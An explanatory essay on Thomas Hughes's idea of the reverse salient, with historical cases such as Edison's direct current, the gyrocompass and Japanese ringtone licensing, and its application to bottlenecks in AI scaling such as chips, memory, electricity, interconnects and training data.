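# Reverse salients: Thomas Hughes's idea of the lagging component, and its use for bottlenecks in AI scaling

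## What Hughes meant by a reverse salient

A reverse salient is a component that has fallen behind the rest of an expanding system and limits what the whole system can do. If a company has the chips for a new AI data centre but cannot get an electricity connection for it, the connection is the reverse salient.

The term comes from Thomas P. Hughes (1923–2014), an American who trained as an engineer and then as a historian of European diplomacy, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes*. Hughes made the term known in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of how the United States, England and Germany built their electricity supplies between 1880 and 1930. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, traced it to Hughes's 1976 article on high-voltage transmission and found the idea without the name in his 1971 biography of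 the inventor Elmer Sperry.

### Large technological systems

Hughes studied large technological systems, in which devices, firms, laws, skills and people work together towards a goal. An electricity supply, for example, includes the power company and the laws that govern it as well as the generators, cables and lamps. Hughes also counted organisations, research programmes and natural resources as components in his 1987 essay "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems", according to Fandom's page-by-page reading notes, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*.

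These things form one system because changing any of them alters the others. Thomas Edison designed electric lighting on that principle. The lamps and generators had to work with the same current. In a passage that Hughes quotes in Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, Edison wrote that "all the parts form one machine" and that if one part fails to work with the others, the whole machine can stop.

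Hughes divided the life of a system into overlapping phases: invention, development, innovation (when factories, sales and service grow up around the invention), transfer to other places, and growth, competition and consolidation. A system can go back to an earlier phase. Much of the work falls to system builders, people such as Edison who bring scattered machines, money and organisations under one plan.

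Reverse salients appear as a system expands, and Hughes explained that power systems kept expanding because managers wanted a better load factor, which is average output over a period divided by maximum output. A power company must own enough plant for the busiest hour of the day, and much of that plant stands idle the rest of the time. The load factor measures how well the company uses its plant. A company that supplies factories by day and homes in the evening has a better load factor than one that supplies only homes, so managers look for new kinds of customer.

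As a system ages, it also gains momentum, a tendency to keep its course because people have put money, skills and interests into it. Hughes did not think this made technology unstoppable. Most of the "mass" in the metaphor is organisations and people with a stake in the system, and people can change course, if slowly.

### The military image

A salient is a part of a military front that juts out towards the enemy, and a reverse salient is a part that has sunk back. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 interview in American Heritage, Hughes recalled a college teacher's lecture on the First World War battle of Verdun. The teacher described a deep German bulge into the French line as a reverse salient. The bulge endangered the French, so they concentrated their forces on straightening the line there.

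The history behind the image is shaky. Any such bend is a salient to one army and a dent to the other, and Hughes did not always put it on the same side. In the interview, the dent is in the French line. In *Networks of Power*, as Shields points out, Hughes wrote of a German fixation on the Verdun reverse salient, without giving a historical reference. "Reverse salient" is also not a standard military term (the usual word is "re-entrant"). Shields searched for the phrase online and found hundreds of results, all of which led to Hughes. None of this hurts the idea much, since it depends only on the picture of a long, uneven line, but it does mean that military history can't settle arguments about the term. The picture also misleads in one respect, because the fronts of that war often stood still for months, while Hughes was writing about systems on the move.

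### From a lag to a critical problem

A reverse salient forms as a system expands towards a goal. The system's parts advance unevenly, until one lags so far behind that further work on the others gains little. Spinuzzi (2004), in *Reading :: Networks of Power*, quotes Hughes's view that reverse salients usually result from "accidents and confluences" that the people in charge fail to foresee, or foresee but cannot counter quickly enough.

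Before inventors can work on a lag, such as distribution that costs too much, someone has to turn it into a definite question with a possible answer. Hughes called such a question a critical problem. Once people have found the reverse salients, he wrote in 1983, "the system tenders can then analyze them as a series of critical problems". One lag can yield several problems, and inventors who choose different ones may build quite different things.

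Inventors then concentrate on the chosen problem. Hughes described how independent inventors read technical journals and the Patent Office's gazette to see what their colleagues were working on. When the young Sperry took up arc lighting, the number of American patents in that field was rising, from eight in 1878 to 62 in 1882. A few years later, inventors knew that alternating-current systems lacked a good motor. Hughes recounts in Invention & Technology that Nikola Tesla and four other inventors, in Germany, Sweden and the United States, patented motors and generators of the same general type almost simultaneously. We would expect this if they were all responding to the same lagging component, although new scientific knowledge that reached all five at once could produce the same pattern.

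Solving the problem tends to bring up another, either because the correction exposes the next-slowest part or because it breaks a part that used to work. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) built a general model on the second effect, in which deliberate improvements to some components cause unintended malfunctions in others. For example, iron hulls and electric motors disturbed ships' magnetic compasses, which led Sperry and others to work on the gyrocompass. Such changes cascade through the system, and the opportunities for invention end only if it settles into equilibrium.

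### Edison's direct current

Hughes's main example is Edison's lighting system, which ran on direct current, a current that flows in one direction. In the 1985 interview he named the lamp filament as one of its reverse salients. Early filaments did not last, and nobody could develop the rest of the system until Edison had a durable one. Another reverse salient was the cost of distributing electricity over a distance, which was hard to reduce.

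A line that delivers power $P$ at voltage $V$ carries a current $I = P/V$. The wires heat up and waste an amount of power equal to the current squared times their resistance $R$:

$$\text{loss} = I^2R = \frac{P^2R}{V^2}$$

Suppose an engineer fixes the power a line must deliver and the power it may lose. If the voltage doubles, the current halves and its square falls to a quarter, so the wires can have four times the resistance for the same loss. Wires of the same length then need only a quarter of the cross-section, and so a quarter of the copper. In general, the copper needed is inversely proportional to the square of the voltage. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz set out this rule in an 1897 textbook chapter, now online as Steinmetz Decoded's *Copper Efficiency of Systems*.

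But doubling the length of a line quadruples the copper it needs, because the wires are twice as long and must have twice the cross-section to keep the total resistance the same. Edison's lamps ran at 110 volts, which kept $V$ low, and each extension outward from the power station cost more than the last.

One remedy was the three-wire system, which the engineer Frank Sprague refined from an English idea, according to ETHW's *AC vs. DC*. It joins two 110-volt generators end to end, so that the two outer wires are 220 volts apart, and runs a third, "neutral" wire from the point between the generators. Each lamp sits between the neutral and one outer wire and still receives 110 volts. When the lamps on the two sides balance, the neutral carries no current and the power in effect travels at 220 volts. The outer wires together then need a quarter of the copper of the old two-wire line, or an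 eighth each. A neutral as thick as the outer wires adds one more eighth:

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

That is a saving of 62.5%, and ETHW gives 62%. ETHW also reports that the area one station could serve grew from one square mile to three. The formula gives a similar increase. If the copper needed for a given load rises with the square of the distance, cutting that need to three eighths lets the same amount of copper reach about 1.6 times as far and serve about 2.7 times the area.

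Engineers could reduce the amount of copper further by adding wires. Steinmetz calculated that a five-wire system with equally thick wires would need less than 16% of the copper in a two-wire system. Edison also tried storage batteries and other arrangements of generators. These measures helped, but they did not completely correct the reverse salient (Dedehayir, 2009, *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*).

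Ten times the voltage needs only a hundredth of the copper. No ordinary household lamp could take 1,100 volts, though, so the saving was open only to a system that could send power at one voltage and use it at another. A transformer does this cheaply. Two coils of wire share an iron core, and a changing current in one coil induces a voltage in the other, higher or lower depending on the number of turns in each. A steady direct current induces nothing, so transformers were no use to Edison. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second and works very well in them, and this is why it won on distance. (The figure of a hundredth applies to the long line alone. The transformers cost money and waste a little power, and the low-voltage wires at the customer's end still need their copper.)

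The new system soon had its own reverse salient. As engineers raised the voltage of transmission lines, power began to escape between the wires. Hughes first used the term for this lag, in the 1976 article. Three engineers, working independently at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell University, solved the problem.

### Conservative and radical invention

The three-wire system and the transformer-based system both addressed the same lag. Hughes classed the three-wire system as a conservative invention because it improved an existing system, direct current, and the transformer-based system as a radical invention because it started a new one. He argued in 1987 that when nobody can correct a reverse salient within the existing system, the problem becomes a radical one, and its solution may bring a new and competing system.

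Large organisations mostly produce conservative inventions, because their staff, equipment and capital are already committed to a line of work. Hughes thought this was a large part of what momentum means in practice. Sperry arranged his career around this tendency. He said he preferred problems that promised a 95 percent breakthrough to those that allowed only a 5 percent refinement, and he tended to leave a field after about five years, when corporations had grown large enough to assign their own staff to its problems.

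In the epilogue to *Networks of Power*, Hughes also made the stronger claim that the continuous appearance and solution of reverse salients gave power systems their internal drive and growing momentum. Shields doubts that this holds in general. Removing a lag releases whatever it was holding back, which may be little if the rest of the system has meanwhile stopped expanding. A radical solution can also shift momentum to a rival system. Hughes's main example supports this second point, since the best solution to direct current's high distribution cost strengthened alternating current at direct current's expense.

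### Bottlenecks, disequilibrium and focusing devices

Hughes preferred "reverse salient" to two more familiar terms, "bottleneck" and "disequilibrium". He told his interviewer in 1985 that "bottleneck" was "too rigid, too simple". A front has many dents of different depths that shift as it advances, whereas a bottle has one fixed neck. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) quotes his 1987 essay, which made the same point by contrasting "uneven and complex change" with "the rigid visual concept of a bottleneck". "Disequilibrium" sounded to him like an abstraction from physical science. He wanted a word for "an extremely complex situation" shaped by individuals, groups, material forces and the influence of history.

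This disagreement is partly about metaphors, and many scholars use "reverse salient" and "bottleneck" interchangeably. Dedehayir draws a more substantive distinction. A bottleneck is the part that currently limits a system's output, whether or not anyone needs more output. A small town's only turbine may limit its electricity supply for years without causing problems. If the town grows and its residents want more power than the turbine can supply, the turbine becomes a reverse salient. An observer can tell them apart by asking whether anyone is trying to make the system do more.

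The lag is also relative to the other parts. "The reverse salient has to be behind something," Hughes said in the interview, and he gave the Apple Macintosh as an example from that time. Apple had pushed the computer ahead of its software, so buyers could not make full use of a fine machine. Someone who examined the software alone might have found nothing wrong.

The idea that a lag attracts inventors is older than Hughes's term. In 1969 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that inventors choose what to work on because certain pressing problems act as "focusing devices." The wish to cut costs cannot explain their choice, he argued, because it applies to every part of every process. These pressing problems often come from imbalances between the steps of a process. Rosenberg later gave the example of bicycle hubs, where a faster way to form the hubs did not raise total output until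 somebody also sped up the drilling that followed. The central step of Hughes's mechanism rests on the same observation, which Hughes extended to a wider system where the slow part need not be a machine.

Scholars disagree about whether reverse salients can be non-technological. Vannuccini and Prytkova, who argue that AI is becoming a large technical system, treat them as purely technological. Dedehayir and Shields also count organisations, finance and the opposition of a local government. Hughes's mention of individuals, groups and historical influences supports the broader reading.

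The broader reading needs limits, or any obstacle would qualify. Shields proposes four conditions. The system must be actively expanding. People able to fix the lag must have noticed it. The lag must be impossible to bypass without giving up an important goal. And it must belong to the system itself. A country's lack of capital to invest, for example, holds back every technology equally, so it is not a reverse salient of any one of them. The condition about noticing is the most debatable. It fits Hughes's interest in what inventors choose to work on, but it implies that a part could hold a system back for years and not be a reverse salient until an engineer noticed it.

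## Historical cases and attempts to measure the lag

Hughes is best known for his history of electricity, but he developed the general model from his work on ships. When he began his biography of Sperry, published accounts treated the 1910 gyrocompass as one in a series of unrelated inventions. The invention made more sense once Hughes looked at the ship as a system and the compass as one of its components.

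### The gyrocompass

Iron hulls and electric motors were introduced on ships from the middle of the nineteenth century, and their magnetic fields disturbed the ships' magnetic compasses. Guns were improving over the same years. A gun aimed one degree off misses by about 17 metres at one kilometre and by about 175 metres at ten, so compass errors mattered more at longer range.

Navies in an arms race had money for research, and by the eve of the First World War several inventors, including Sperry, had introduced gyrocompasses. A gyrocompass finds north using a fast-spinning wheel and the earth's rotation, and magnetic fields do not affect it.

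An old, familiar instrument had begun to lag because the ship around it had changed and navies wanted to shoot further. This fits the definition of a reverse salient very well, but it can't count as a test of the idea, because Hughes derived the model from this case. Hughes also came to think that the episode gave "too narrow" a picture. Established manufacturers rarely wanted Sperry's new devices, so he often had to create both the device and a company to make and sell it.

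### Missiles, ringtones and plastic

Other scholars have since applied the idea to systems that Hughes did not study. In 1987 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote about ballistic missile guidance. Gyroscopes in the missile track its orientation, and small errors in them can cause a large miss at the target. In Dedehayir's summary of the case, the gyroscopes were the reverse salient if the goal was accuracy. The laboratory of the engineer Charles Stark Draper pursued maximum accuracy, partly because its staff knew how to solve that problem. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, put reliability and cost first when choosing guidance technology. In Hughes's account of MacKenzie's work, the result was more than one "best" solution. Better accuracy in turn changed what strategists wanted missiles to do.

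Takeishi and Lee (2004), in *Mobile Music Business in Japan and Korea*, found an organisational reverse salient in the licensing of ringtones, then the most popular paid service on the mobile internet in both countries. The system for selling music to phone owners included phone networks, handsets, music sites and the bodies that license music. In Japan one society, JASRAC, managed the rights to most tunes. A site paid it five yen for a short melody and could offer almost any popular song, and JASRAC pursued sites that gave melodies away without permission. In Korea nobody kept accurate records of downloads, so sites paid the copyright association 6.5% to 8% of their revenue instead. Some rights holders did not belong to the association and demanded extra payment, and unlicensed free services competed with the legal ones.

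In 2002 Japanese phone users spent 80 to 90 billion yen on ringtones, while the whole Korean market for mobile music was worth 11 billion. Takeishi and Lee think copyright explains part of this eightfold difference, but that is hard to establish from two countries. Japan had about three times Korea's population and three times its income per head, so we would expect a ninefold difference from the size of the economies alone. Takeishi and Lee answer that Japan's handset sales were only three times Korea's and its car sales only four times. This is a fair reply, but the Korean service also started seven months later, and tastes may have differed.

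Later events in Japan are better evidence. New phones could play recordings instead of bare melodies, and a seller of recordings needs permission from lyricists, singers, musicians and record companies as well as composers. JASRAC could not grant all of these permissions. Record companies sold only the songs they controlled, and many popular songs were unavailable. An arrangement that had worked well fell behind because the phones had improved, much as the compass had fallen behind the ship. In Korea, meanwhile, the weakness of the old arrangements led officials, record companies and online sellers to work together on new licensing bodies, as Hughes would have expected. By early 2004, most of the big ringtone sellers there had moved into recorded songs.

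*PVC plastic* (Mulder and Knot, 2001) follows PVC through a series of obstacles, which Dedehayir lists in order. PVC was difficult to process, and then the finished products were poor quality. Later, people worried about the health of those exposed to factory waste. Finally, it turned out that vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC, causes cancer.

The goal widened from making a usable plastic to making one without harming people. Engineers can improve processing and quality, but nobody can make vinyl chloride itself harmless, so manufacturers can only keep it away from people or switch to another material. Hughes thought a lag like this might lead to a rival system. PVC has proved hard to replace, however, so momentum can apparently keep a system in use despite an uncorrected lag. Iles, Martin and Rosen use PVC in *Undoing Chemical Industry Lock-ins* to show how difficult it could be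 for companies to adopt safer chemistry.

### Measuring the gap

We cannot tell how large the lag was in any of these cases. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008), in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, proposed measuring lag as the performance of the leading subsystem minus that of the lagging one at a given date.

$$\Delta p(t) = p_{\text{lead}}(t) - p_{\text{lag}}(t)$$

They tried it on personal computers from 1996 to 2006, with games as the lagging subsystem. They compared the speed of Intel and AMD processors, in megahertz, with the minimum speed that games required. They also compared the memory of graphics processors, in megabytes, with the minimum that games required. They had 161 data points for processors, 88 for graphics processors and more than a thousand for games in each comparison.

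Games lagged behind the hardware throughout the period. The gap between games and processor speed widened to about 2,300 megahertz in 2003 and then narrowed, while the gap between games and graphics memory kept growing.

The second result is less striking than it sounds. Graphics memory usually went up by doubling, from 8 megabytes to 16 and then 32, and Dedehayir and Mäkinen acknowledge that this inflates the gap. Suppose that the best memory starts at $p_0$ and doubles every $T$ years, and that games always require what the best hardware offered $\tau$ years earlier. Then

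$$\Delta p(t) = p_0\,2^{t/T}\left(1 - 2^{-\tau/T}\right)$$

The bracketed term is constant, so the gap doubles every $T$ years even though games never fall further behind in time. For parts that improve exponentially, a delay in years or a ratio would measure the lag better than a difference.

A more serious problem is that the gap does not show that games held the computer back. A minimum requirement describes the weakest machine on which a game will run, and publishers have good reason to keep it low because many customers own old machines. Dedehayir and Mäkinen suggest that publishers wait for new hardware to spread. If so, the constraint was the old computers in people's homes. Hardware makers may also have pushed ahead for reasons unrelated to games. Dedehayir and Mäkinen also concluded that the size of the gap did not determine how well games performed as products, and they advised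 developers to compete on other things, which is strange advice if games were the part that limited the system.

The measure also requires a unit that both parts share. It works when both are measured in megahertz or both in megabytes, but a copyright society and a mobile phone have no obvious unit in common.

### Hindsight and disputed goals

The idea has spread. Dedehayir searched journal articles from 1983 to 2008 for the phrase "reverse salient" and found 97 that used it, in 59 journals, the earliest from 1990. Their subjects ranged from railways and aviation to banking and musical instruments. He classed 46 as deep uses, because the author at least identified a reverse salient in a particular system, and 51 as shallow uses, which mostly mentioned the term or discussed theory. The number of articles rose over time, but he did not correct for growth in the number of journals and researchers,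 and he left out books.

The forty-six applications offer only limited support for the idea, because an article counted as deep if its author named a reverse salient, whether or not the author had ruled out other explanations. The search also probably missed articles by scholars who looked for a reverse salient and found none, since they would have had little reason to use the phrase.

Historians also choose their cases knowing how things turned out. Because we know that the gyrocompass succeeded, we can easily see the magnetic compass as the part that needed fixing, but it is harder to say which part a naval engineer would have picked in 1890. Inventors who tried to fix a lagging component and failed also leave fewer records and attract fewer biographers.

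Joerges (1999), in *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, found related habits across the research field that Hughes helped to start. Researchers tended to credit successes to individuals and blame failures on "the system". They seldom studied users, and they had not worked out how to include numbers in their stories. Hughes's stages of growth fitted French railways, American telephones and German roads so readily that Joerges saw them as a basic plot for such histories, although Renate Mayntz and Volker Schneider found no such sequence in government-controlled communication systems such as teletext. Joerges also drew on the historian David Nye, who described early American electrification as a muddle of competing schemes and public spectacles. Governments and companies later wrote tidier official histories. If Nye is right, the people involved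 may have seen a much less orderly advance than Hughes's metaphor of a front line suggests.

Hughes described lags that lasted. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single, cheap electricity supply, while greater London had 65 utilities, 49 types of supply system and ten different frequencies. Hughes found nothing wrong with British science or equipment. British engineers blamed the law, which confined electricity supply within old local boundaries. They had identified the obstacle but could not remove it by invention, because local authorities could not regulate or buy a system that stretched beyond their borders, and the British valued local government.

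Whether a part lags depends on what people want from the system, and London's engineers and its local authorities wanted different things. Missile accuracy is the clearest example. Draper's laboratory saw an imprecise gyroscope as the thing to fix. For an agency that wanted a cheap missile that would reliably launch, the same gyroscope might have been good enough, and the lagging part would have been elsewhere. Nobody could settle the matter by looking up the official goal, because the goal shifted as accuracy improved. Shields reports a similar objection from Shannon Brown, who studied the electrification of the US Army. Brown found that the apparent hindrances were administrative rather than technological and reflected individual officers' preferences, which were rational in a military setting.

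Even when people agree on the goal, they may not know that the slow part limits the whole. According to Shields, Ann Fitzpatrick avoided the term "reverse salient" for this reason when she wrote about the development of thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos. The term implies that a lag restrains the entire system, but she was studying the problems of one laboratory, so she preferred to write about critical problems.

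One defence is that Hughes offered a way to read complicated histories, not a law that predicts them. His own words mostly support this. In the 1991 essay he wrote that "articulating patterns of change helps us see our world in new ways", and he argued at length against the belief that engineering problems have one best solution. He claimed only that changes to some components "often" cause trouble in others. But he went further in holding that equilibrium ends the opportunities for invention, which is a general claim that could turn out to be false, and in hoping that engineers and managers would use the new history in their work.

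The defence is reasonable, but if the idea predicts nothing, no failed prediction can count against it, and a determined reader can find a reverse salient in almost any history. Joerges raised this worry about the field in general when he asked how scholars could control their interpretations. He admitted that his own had changed considerably in a short time, in ways he found hard to explain.

### Four questions to ask

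Someone who thinks they have found a reverse salient can guard against much of this by answering four questions, preferably before the outcome is known.

1. What is the goal, and who holds it? If the people in charge disagree, they may each have a different reverse salient.
2. What shows that this part limits the goal? The best evidence comes from changing something, as with the faster drilling in Rosenberg's bicycle example. A gap between two curves is much weaker evidence.
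3. Is effort moving there? Patents, spending, hiring and new organisations are all signs of it. If there is none, perhaps the part doesn't matter much, or perhaps the people who could fix it lack the power or the incentive. Effort alone proves little, since inventors also crowd into fashionable fields.
4. Can people correct the lag within the system? If they can, we should expect a run of conservative inventions. If they can't, a rival system may take over, but the old one may also carry on for decades with the lag in place, as PVC has.

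## Chips, power, interconnects and data as lagging parts of AI

In 2021 Vannuccini and Prytkova applied Hughes's scheme to AI. They described AI as a large technological system whose three main parts are algorithms, compute and data, and they kept those parts in the 2024 journal version of their work. For each reverse salient, they asked whether AI had too little of an input or the wrong kind.

They thought AI had too little data and too few programmers and managers who understood it. Standard chip designs did not suit the calculations in neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI. Data quality was also a problem, because nobody had set up a well-designed and regulated way to store and share data. Too many competing programming tools slowed the move to a standard design. Algorithms were also over-specialised, since developers tuned each one for accuracy on a single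 task, so few customers would want a chip designed for it.

Much of this list is out of date. A single language model can now translate, write programs and describe pictures. Almost all large language models share one basic design, the transformer, so chipmakers can build for it, and Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips. The complaint about chips is now mostly that there are too few. Skills are harder to judge, partly because AI does some of the programming. Data still causes both kinds of trouble.

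Vannuccini and Prytkova also suspected that AI's momentum might fade. They plotted accuracy against model size and found that each increase in size bought less accuracy than the last. Investors were not put off. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI’s Scale*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. (This is the same Donald MacKenzie who studied missile guidance.)

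Electricity is missing from the 2021 list of reverse salients, although people now argue about it more than almost any other input. Anyone who divides AI into algorithms, compute and data will tend to look for lags in those three. Vannuccini and Prytkova's purely technological view of reverse salients is hard to reconcile with their own examples of scarce managers and unregulated data. It would also leave out one of the worst delays in supplying power, which comes from the rules of the queue for grid connections.

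Whether money can fix a lag also matters for forecasting AI. When manufacturers know how to make more of something, high prices pay for new factories and the shortage eventually ends. Other lags remain, however much people spend on existing methods, until someone invents a new method or changes the rules. Both kinds can hold a system back, but Hughes's account of critical problems and inventors mainly concerns the second.

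### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor to do the calculations and memory to hold the numbers. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor, so data travels only a short distance. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that Nvidia's main AI processor was due to take up only about 5% of the relevant production capacity in 2024 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes it. As with Rosenberg's bicycle hubs, the slow step was the one that followed, in this case packaging, where capacity was much tighter. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024 and then increase it by 60% a year through 2026. These were the company's own plans, and new plants needed specially trained staff and complex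 equipment from many suppliers.

Memory makers increased their output of high-bandwidth memory partly by taking capacity away from ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. This is now raising phone prices. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the December forecast of the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, and annual shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. Shipments have already begun to fall, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that quarter's drop to memory costs.

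This is good evidence that memory is scarce, but weaker evidence that the shortage holds AI back. AI companies can outbid phone makers, and IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and other servers first. The phone industry has therefore absorbed much of the shortage. AI companies pay more for memory and may also wait for it, but we can't tell from phone sales how long they wait.

It does look as though building more factories can end the shortage. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. The research firm TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling in early 2028 as supply grows, if growth in server shipments slows, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). Other industry sources think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. The forecasts differ on how long the factories will take, and none depends on a new kind of memory.

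### Electricity

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that this would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, an average of roughly 44 gigawatts, or the output of 44 large nuclear reactors running continuously. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable's report of the projection, lists grid connection delays and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on growth. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can now support.

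In the United States, connecting to the grid is a bigger obstacle than generating electricity. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and whether the lines need upgrading. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Operators take applications in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait for years behind a less important one. Solving this requires new rules rather than new inventions, as it did in Hughes's London, where the law kept the electricity supply divided.

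Equipment is late as well. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the research institute NYU DRI, puts the wait for an electrical transformer at four or five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, though it is unclear how much of that will only be delayed.

AI companies have responded by building their own power plants. The energy research firm Cleanview found 46 such projects for data centres, 90% of them announced in 2025, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*. Most burn natural gas. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate that a plant for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion, and that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. That revenue figure is very high, but even at a tenth of it the plant would cost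 only six months' revenue, so a company can afford to pay double for power that arrives sooner. SemiAnalysis' *US grid constraints towards 40GW* reports plans for private supplies of more than five gigawatts in Texas, where permits for gas plants are easier to get.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will delay American data centres by months, not years. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data centre, so power would still cost far less than chips even if its price tripled. It also argues that American electricity supply was flat for decades because demand was flat.

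Epoch AI assumed that American AI would need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looked for places to find it:

- Two of the three largest makers of gas turbines plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of them by then.
- Solar installation at the 2024 rate would add 200 gigawatts in five years, though only about 40 of those would count as dependable supply for data centres.
- Data centres could use the grid's spare capacity if they agreed to cut back at the busiest times. One estimate is that cutting their use by 0.25% over the year would make room for 76 gigawatts.

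A data centre that cuts back on the hottest afternoons would improve the grid's load factor, just as Hughes's managers wanted.

The turbine figure needs to be cut sharply, because it rests on the manufacturers' own plans and American customers provide only 20% to 40% of their revenue. If that share holds, the two firms would supply between 40 and 80 gigawatts to the whole country for all uses. Solar would raise the total to between 80 and 120 gigawatts, and AI would have to compete with other users for it. The case therefore depends heavily on data centres cutting back at peak times, which nobody has tried on this scale. Google has agreed to do so in Indiana and Tennessee, but technology companies objected to a plan that would have let the largest American grid operator require it.

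*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the seemingly opposite premise that electricity is the most binding constraint on American compute. But electricity can be the tightest constraint today and still delay a determined company by only a few months.

### Links between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips. Each does part of a calculation and must exchange results with others before starting the next. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* points out that a chip's top speed therefore matters less than whether the system can keep working without waiting for memory, networks or storage.

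Epoch AI estimated that one step in a server with eight Nvidia chips takes at least 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for exchanging data between chips. A chip that calculated instantly would therefore shorten the step by only a third. Each of a transformer's many layers needs eight such steps for every batch of training data, or about 110 microseconds. In the standard arrangement, each doubling of the number of servers adds about ten microseconds to a step because the exchange takes longer.

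These delays are small today because developers process millions of words in each batch, so the calculation takes much longer than the exchange. Bigger models have more layers to compute one after another. Developers can also make the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size the extra data improves the model very little.

Estimates differ on how large a training run must be before these delays become serious. Researchers measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 put the limit from these delays at between $3\times10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the hard limit within that range, at $2\times10^{31}$, but finds that moving data starts to limit training at $2\times10^{28}$, which is only a thousand times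 the compute used for GPT-4 and within reach this decade if growth continues.

Training across several sites is one way round a local shortage of power, but it makes the links longer. Suppose that data centres are training a model with 16 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and store each in 8 bits. To combine their updates in the usual way, each site has to send about twice the size of the model. Over a link that carries 51.2 trillion bits a second, this takes

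$$\frac{2 \times 16\times10^{12} \times 8}{51.2\times10^{12}} = 5 \text{ seconds}$$

More fibre and switches would shorten these five seconds, and Epoch AI thought both were cheap compared with the chips. They would not shorten the 110 milliseconds that signals take to travel twice round an 11,000-kilometre loop, because light in glass covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. The only way to work around that delay is to exchange updates less often.

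Engineers are working on the connections both between chips and between sites. The online *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2023 paper by Google engineers on an "optically reconfigurable supercomputer", which uses optical switches to change how groups of chips connect. It also lists work on "low-communication" training, in which each site takes many steps alone before the sites combine their results. In October 2025 Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, according to the summaries in its *AI energy use*. It expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests that long-distance links are not yet the main bottleneck.

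### Data

Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks this text is running out. In a talk that MacKenzie quotes, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said "we've achieved peak data", because there is only one internet.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), some 30 times as many as the largest known training set. Developers usually increase a model's parameters in proportion to its training data, so using 30 times the data would mean 30 times the parameters and about 900 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, they would use up the web's text in about five years. Pictures and video might together add about as much data again.

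Synthetic (AI-generated) data might put off the limit much further. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A computer can run a thousand attempts at a program, keep those that pass the tests and train the next model on them. Epoch AI estimated that relying on synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed for a model, so the lack of data would become a need for more chips and power. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a delay of six months.

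Checking is harder in other fields. MacKenzie spoke to Lonneke van der Plas, who works on language models for Maltese. Much of the Maltese online is bad machine translation, and she finds that a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on a careful selection.

The most recent evidence comes from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from this text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A common formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, is

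$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. If $D$ stops growing, the last term stops shrinking. A bigger model then helps less and less, and the loss levels off.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster, though the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published the loss record of its base models, tested on the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. METR used OpenAI's figures, so both papers rely on one company's record.

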